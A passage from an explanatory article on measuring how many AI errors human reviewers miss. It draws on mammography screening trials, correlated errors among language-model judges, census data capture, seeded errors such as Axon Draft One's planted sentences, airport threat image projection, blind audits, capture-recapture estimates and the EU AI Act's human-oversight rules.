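| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI-supported method was not substantially worse. The difference in the share of cancers caught is unlikely to be due to chance.

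So a machine can improve screening even when radiologists see its output. The trial can't show whether a blind design would have done better or worse, because no group used one. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of giving the riskiest mammograms a second reader.

Showing readers an AI's output does not always help. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, pairs of radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and discussed their findings. When they could see an AI's assessment, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms. Showing two readers the same machine output can also increase *r*, even if they never see each other's decisions.

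### Can a second language model replace the person?

Paying a person to read everything is expensive, so a team might compare the answers of two language models and ask a person only when the answers differ. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

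Models from the same company shared more errors, but using models from different companies did not remove the overlap. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and size. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

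These correlations also distort grading. When one model graded another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

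With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

The second model would therefore repeat about 60% of the first one's errors, so comparing their answers would expose only about 40%. Many human reviewers who worked from a draft did at least as well.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth as

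*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

They made ten judges out of five small open-weight models by prompting each model in two ways. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth 1.4. (This measures how much statistical evidence the group provides, and it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.)

A weaker model can be more independent without being more useful. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. With these rates, a version of the formula for readers of unequal skill implies that a small model would still repeat about 45% of a leading model's errors. It also implies that the two would disagree on 35% of items, compared with 6.5% for two leading models, so the team would save little human work.

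Voting can also throw away right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A person who investigated every dissenting answer could therefore catch many errors that the vote would miss, but would also have to investigate many dissenting answers that were wrong.

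Some of the measured correlation may come from the questions. If a question has one very tempting wrong option, models with little else in common may all choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. Errors in the answer key can also make models that agree on the right answer seem to share an error. The adjustment matters for comparing models, but a team that relies on their agreement will miss a shared error whatever caused it.

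People's errors may be less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures describe the size and direction of errors in forecasts, so they can't be used directly in the formula for right and wrong answers. They also don't show how often people and machines make the same errors. Yan Chen's mammography test gives some idea of that. Readers working alone found most of the cancers the AI tool had missed, but they found fewer than half when its output was on the screen. This is a strong argument for keeping a human reader and hiding the machine's answer from them.

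### Letting the machine decide when it is confident

Reading everything twice still takes a lot of human time. Many organisations instead accept the machine's answer when its confidence is high and send the rest to people. The United States used this method, called routing by confidence, to read the forms from its 2000 census.

Software read the handwritten answers and ticked boxes, and people typed in whatever it rejected as unclear. Conklin (2003), in *Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System*, reports these typical error rates:

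| How the answer was captured | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Software read handwriting | 1.0–1.1% |
| Software read ticked boxes | 1.2–1.5% |
| People typed what the software rejected | 4.8–5.3% |

People made more errors because they got the hardest answers, so the table doesn't show that software read better than people.

The census normally accepted only one reading of each answer, so only the later evaluation used two independent readers. Staff typed in the answers from a sample of about 1.5 million forms, and clerks compared these typed answers with the software's readings. The researchers built their file of errors from the cases where the two differed, so it probably left out mistakes that both had made. Conklin also warns that complicated editing rules confused the staff who typed in the sample, which added some errors to the results.

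In the sample, the software accepted 78.9% of the handwritten answers, which saved people from typing almost 25 million of them. To see which errors remain, suppose the machine decides a share *c* of items alone and gets a share *m* of them wrong, while people get a share *h* of the rest wrong. Then

outgoing error rate = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*h*

With the census figures, this is about 0.8% + 1.1% = 1.9%. The estimate is rough because the 5% error rate for typing also includes ticked boxes. Better reviewers could reduce only the 1.1%, because nobody looked at the answers that account for the 0.8%.

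A team can require higher machine confidence before accepting an answer, but this takes more human time and doesn't catch errors the machine makes with very high confidence. Such errors can occur on material that looks easy. When the census clerks looked for the causes of misreadings, one of the most common findings was that the answer was clearly written and they could find no reason for the mistake.

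A common measure of a language model's confidence is how consistently it repeats an answer when asked several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong. On 12 of them, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, with average confidence of about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample is very small, and the overlap could be chance. But such an error could go unnoticed even if a reviewer asked the model several times and compared its answer with that of another company's model.

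Breast screening programmes differ in how they handle the cases that are easy for the AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which the AI alone decides the confident cases and two radiologists read the others. If the AI confidently clears a woman who has cancer, no radiologist sees her mammogram. MASAI gave the low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist instead of none, which saved less work but meant the radiologist could catch such errors. In the German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI labelled 59.4% of mammograms as normal, but radiologists could still send those women for further assessment, and found 20 cancers by doing so.

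## How can an organisation measure what its reviewers miss?

Suppose reviewers in two departments each change 3% of the drafts they see. In the first department, the model gets 3% of its answers wrong and the reviewers fix them all. In the second, the model gets 15% wrong and the reviewers fix a fifth of them. Both departments have the same correction rate, but 12% of the second department's finished answers are wrong.

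As with the Swedish census verifiers, a low correction rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewer is inattentive. To find out which, an organisation has to learn about some errors without relying on the reviewer to notice them.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way is to plant seeded errors:

1. Take drafts that someone has already confirmed are right, and put a realistic error into each. On the emissions screen, this could mean changing 533 to 869.
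2. Mix these drafts randomly into the ordinary work.
3. Count how many of the errors reviewers correct.
4. Remove the rest before anyone uses the work. If the drafts are commands for an agent to run, the system must block the planted ones whatever the reviewer clicks.

If reviewers correct 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%. With *n* seeded errors and an estimated rate *d*, the usual 95% margin of error is about

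1.96 × √[*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*]

The margin of error here is 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 seeded errors, and doing so for each of ten reviewers would take about 3,700.

The estimate also gives a rough count of the model's own errors that reviewers missed. If the same reviewers corrected 90 of the model's errors, a 60% detection rate implies that there were 150 and that 60 remain. The number remaining would be about 105 at the low end of the range, a detection rate of 46%, and about 32 at the high end, 74%.

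This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the model made 160 errors and reviewers corrected 80 of them, or 50%, but caught 80% of the seeded errors. The organisation would estimate that the model made 100 errors and that 20 remain, when the true number remaining is 80.

An organisation could make the test harder by reusing mistakes its model has made. Mistakes that passed review and came to light later are better material than past corrections, which include only mistakes a reviewer was able to catch. For a similar reason, OpenAI's contractors checked that an existing critic sometimes missed the bugs they planted. Planting errors makes them more common, which probably makes reviewers better at spotting them. If 1% of drafts contain a real error and the organisation plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see three times as many errors as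 usual.

Statistics Sweden built a related tool for its 1970 census, a "master set" of job descriptions and other entries whose correct codes it already knew. Lyberg explains that managers can use such a set during production to see whether a coder is getting worse, but the office used it for two weeks before production began and found that it worked best for training.

### Projected threats in airport screening

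Very few passengers carry bombs, so an airport can't judge its X-ray screeners by the bombs they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb or another prohibited item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener noticed the item and gives them feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

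Four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners, suggest that the scores are meaningful, because they predicted the results of covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. At that reliability, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the formula above, a screener who catches 80 of 100 images has a margin of error of 8 points, so an organisation can use the score to identify a struggling screener but not to rank two colleagues of similar ability. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling data over time and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners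 need to find.

Continuous testing can also reveal problems that an annual exam would miss. CASRA (2018), a security research centre in Zurich, describes a study of projection data in which screeners' detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

Projection plausibly makes screeners better at finding real threats, since it gives them practice and feedback and makes threats less rare, but this is harder to establish. Projection scores and covert test results could be linked even if screeners learned nothing from the projected images, because good screeners would do well on both. To measure an improvement, an airport would have to compare covert test results for similar screeners who work with and without projection.

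The images also have to look real. Screeners who rated a representative sample judged that 24% had visible artifacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. A screener who learns to spot the artifacts would score higher without becoming better at finding bombs.

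### Squirrels in police reports

Draft One, from the police technology company Axon, drafts officers' reports from body camera audio. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a department can set the software to insert "obvious errors" into the draft, such as a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Officers can't submit or copy the report until they have removed these errors.

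Few departments seem to want this setting. Stanley (2024) reports for the American Civil Liberties Union, in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, that Axon's chief executive said "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". This is the best available evidence of how often agencies use the setting, but it includes no figure and may be out of date. Axon still offered the setting in May 2026.

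Even where a department turns it on, the setting doesn't measure how many planted errors officers catch. The software blocks any report that still contains a planted error, so every submitted report is free of them, even if the officer missed some at first. To calculate a detection rate, Axon would have to record how many remained when the officer first tried to submit, and the log entries listed in its guide don't include this.

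The planted sentences are also far easier to spot than the mistakes that matter. The digital rights group EFF (2025) asks whether the software might treat a suspect's "yeah", said only to show that they are listening, as agreement or a confession. An officer could delete a planted sentence about squirrels and still miss a mistake like this. Axon has a good reason to keep the planted errors absurd, though, since a realistic one left in a report could help to convict somebody. A department could avoid this risk by testing officers with realistic errors in practice reports.

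Departments can also require officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of a draft's words. This has the same weakness as any correction rate, because it counts edits whether or not they fix errors. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering sentences. If the draft is already accurate, requiring officers to change a fifth of it could introduce mistakes.

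### Redoing a random sample

Seeded errors test reviewers on mistakes that somebody chose. To learn how they handle the model's own mistakes, an organisation can have someone redo part of the work blind:

1. Draw a random sample of finished items, including ones that reviewers approved unchanged.
2. Have another person answer each item from the source, without seeing the draft or the reviewer's decision.
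3. If the answers differ, have an arbitrator settle the case without knowing where each answer came from.
4. Compare the settled answer with both the original draft and the reviewed version.

Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 drafts, approve 9,000 and change 1,000. The organisation audits some of each:

| | Approved drafts | Changed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Audited | 300 | 100 |
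| Audit result | 12 wrong | 90 errors fixed, 10 right answers spoiled |
| Estimate for the total | 360 errors missed | 900 errors fixed, 100 right answers spoiled |

The drafts therefore contained about 1,260 errors, and reviewers fixed 900 of them, a detection rate of 71%. The 360 missed errors and the 100 spoiled answers give an outgoing error rate of 4.6%. If the organisation had audited only the changed drafts, it would have learned that 90% of the changes were right, but it would have learned nothing about the missed errors.

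The estimate of 360 missed errors is based on only 12 found in the sample. The true number could easily be anywhere from 160 to 560, so the detection rate could be between 62% and 85%. Auditing more of the approved drafts would narrow this range most.

The person who redoes the work also makes mistakes. If they get 2% of the 300 approved items wrong, they will produce about six false alarms, so the third step matters. Experts need the same check, since Lyberg reports that the Swedish census's own expert coders were inconsistent.

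Random audits work poorly for very rare errors. If one command in 1,000 is destructive, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Seeded errors are more practical in such cases, because the organisation decides how many to plant.

### Estimating errors that nobody found

Two imperfect checks can also reveal something about the errors that both missed. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

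Suppose two people separately check the same drafts, each working from an uncorrected copy. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second person found half of the errors that the first one found. If the checks are independent, the second person probably found about half of *all* the errors, so the total is about 60. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

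Together, the two people found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 that neither found. With such small numbers, the true number missed could be anywhere from almost none to about 20 through chance alone.

A bigger problem is that the checks are rarely independent. Suppose there are another 30 errors so plausible that neither person could catch them. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 90 and 40 errors remain unfound instead of 10. If the checks had been independent, only about 13 of the 90 errors would have been found by both people. The larger overlap of 20 makes the estimate too low.

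Less extreme dependence has the same effect. Both checkers tend to notice obvious errors, and if both see the same draft or the same AI critique, they are likely to overlook the same things. A second language model would often make a poor second checker for the same reason. An organisation should therefore treat the 10 as a likely minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If one person mainly checks names and the other mainly checks figures, few of their findings will overlap, even if they miss little between them. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they add to each person's count but seldom to the overlap. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the reported errors are real before doing the calculation.

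### When a checker lets bad batches pass

In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a sample from a batch to decide whether the whole batch passes. The US health statistics office used this method for medical coding, and a rejected batch had to be entirely recoded.

Harris calculates what happens when the inspector misses errors. The plan takes 90 records from a batch and accepts the batch if the inspector finds no more than seven errors. If 14% of the codes in the batch are wrong, the sample contains about 12.6 errors on average, and a perfect inspector will nearly always reject the batch. An inspector who misses half of the errors will find about 6.3 on average and will usually accept it.

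The table shows the chance that the batch passes. The last column is calculated in the same way, but with a lower limit to allow for the errors the inspector misses.

| Codes wrong in the batch | Inspector finds every error, limit of 7 | Inspector misses half, limit of 7 | Inspector misses half, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97% | Almost 100% | 89% |
| 14% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

An inspector who misses half of the errors makes little difference to good batches but lets most of the bad ones through. Lowering the limit to three solves most of this problem, but it also means rejecting 11% of good batches instead of 3%. An organisation can adjust the limit only if it knows what share of errors its inspectors miss, and it needs seeded errors or a blind audit to measure that. If it assumes that they catch everything, it may release bad batches for years while its records show that every batch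 passed inspection.

A larger sample also helps. Even with a perfect inspector, a batch with 10% of its codes wrong has a 30% chance of passing the 90-record plan. It had almost no chance of passing the office's earlier plan, which sampled 900 records and allowed 45 errors.

### Keeping the original draft

To calculate a detection rate from a blind audit, an auditor needs the draft as well as the finished answer. An auditor who has only a body camera recording and the final police report can find the remaining errors, but can't tell whether the officer or the software introduced them, or how many others the officer removed. Generating the draft again may not help, because the software could produce a different one.

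An organisation has a reason not to measure its reviewers' mistakes, because doing so may create evidence against it. Axon's Draft One used to delete its drafts, and EFF found in 2025 that this was deliberate. An Axon product manager had explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. In the United States, prosecutors must give the defence any evidence in their possession that suggests innocence, and a draft that contradicts the final report might qualify.

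California police no longer have this choice. Under the law set out in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the AI and which footage went into the report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* gives the law as codified, in the version in force since January 2026.

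The law makes an audit possible but doesn't require one, so an agency can comply by storing drafts without ever comparing them with the final reports.

Axon responded to the new legislation by adding an option, off by default, to save the original draft. The saved draft is the version the officer sees before starting to edit. It doesn't include the squirrels, which the software adds later, and Axon doesn't save the officer's intermediate edits. An auditor can still compare the first draft with the final report and the recording, which is enough to measure how well officers catch the software's real errors.

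### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. It covers only high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. In the European Commission's text, the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, interpret its output and override it.

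The article does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers detect, or require providers to reduce automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that providers may treat the duty as a notice requirement and simply tell users that the bias exists. Such a notice is unlikely to be enough, since a general warning did little to help Skitka's students.

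Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading of the article. Because it requires effective oversight, they think someone must assess whether the measures against automation bias work. They also point out that the organisations using the systems, not the providers, control the workload, staffing and much of the training. Article 26 requires those organisations to assign competent, trained overseers but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think these organisations should also have to address the causes of automation bias that they control, but courts have yet to settle this.

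None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The technical standards that would explain how to comply are also late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

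Enforcement will be difficult even then, because a single wrong approval rarely proves automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what overseers learned about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. An approval after two seconds would suggest that nobody read the draft, but a reviewer can also spend ten minutes on it and miss the error. Results from seeded errors or blind audits would be much better evidence, if the organisation had collected them.
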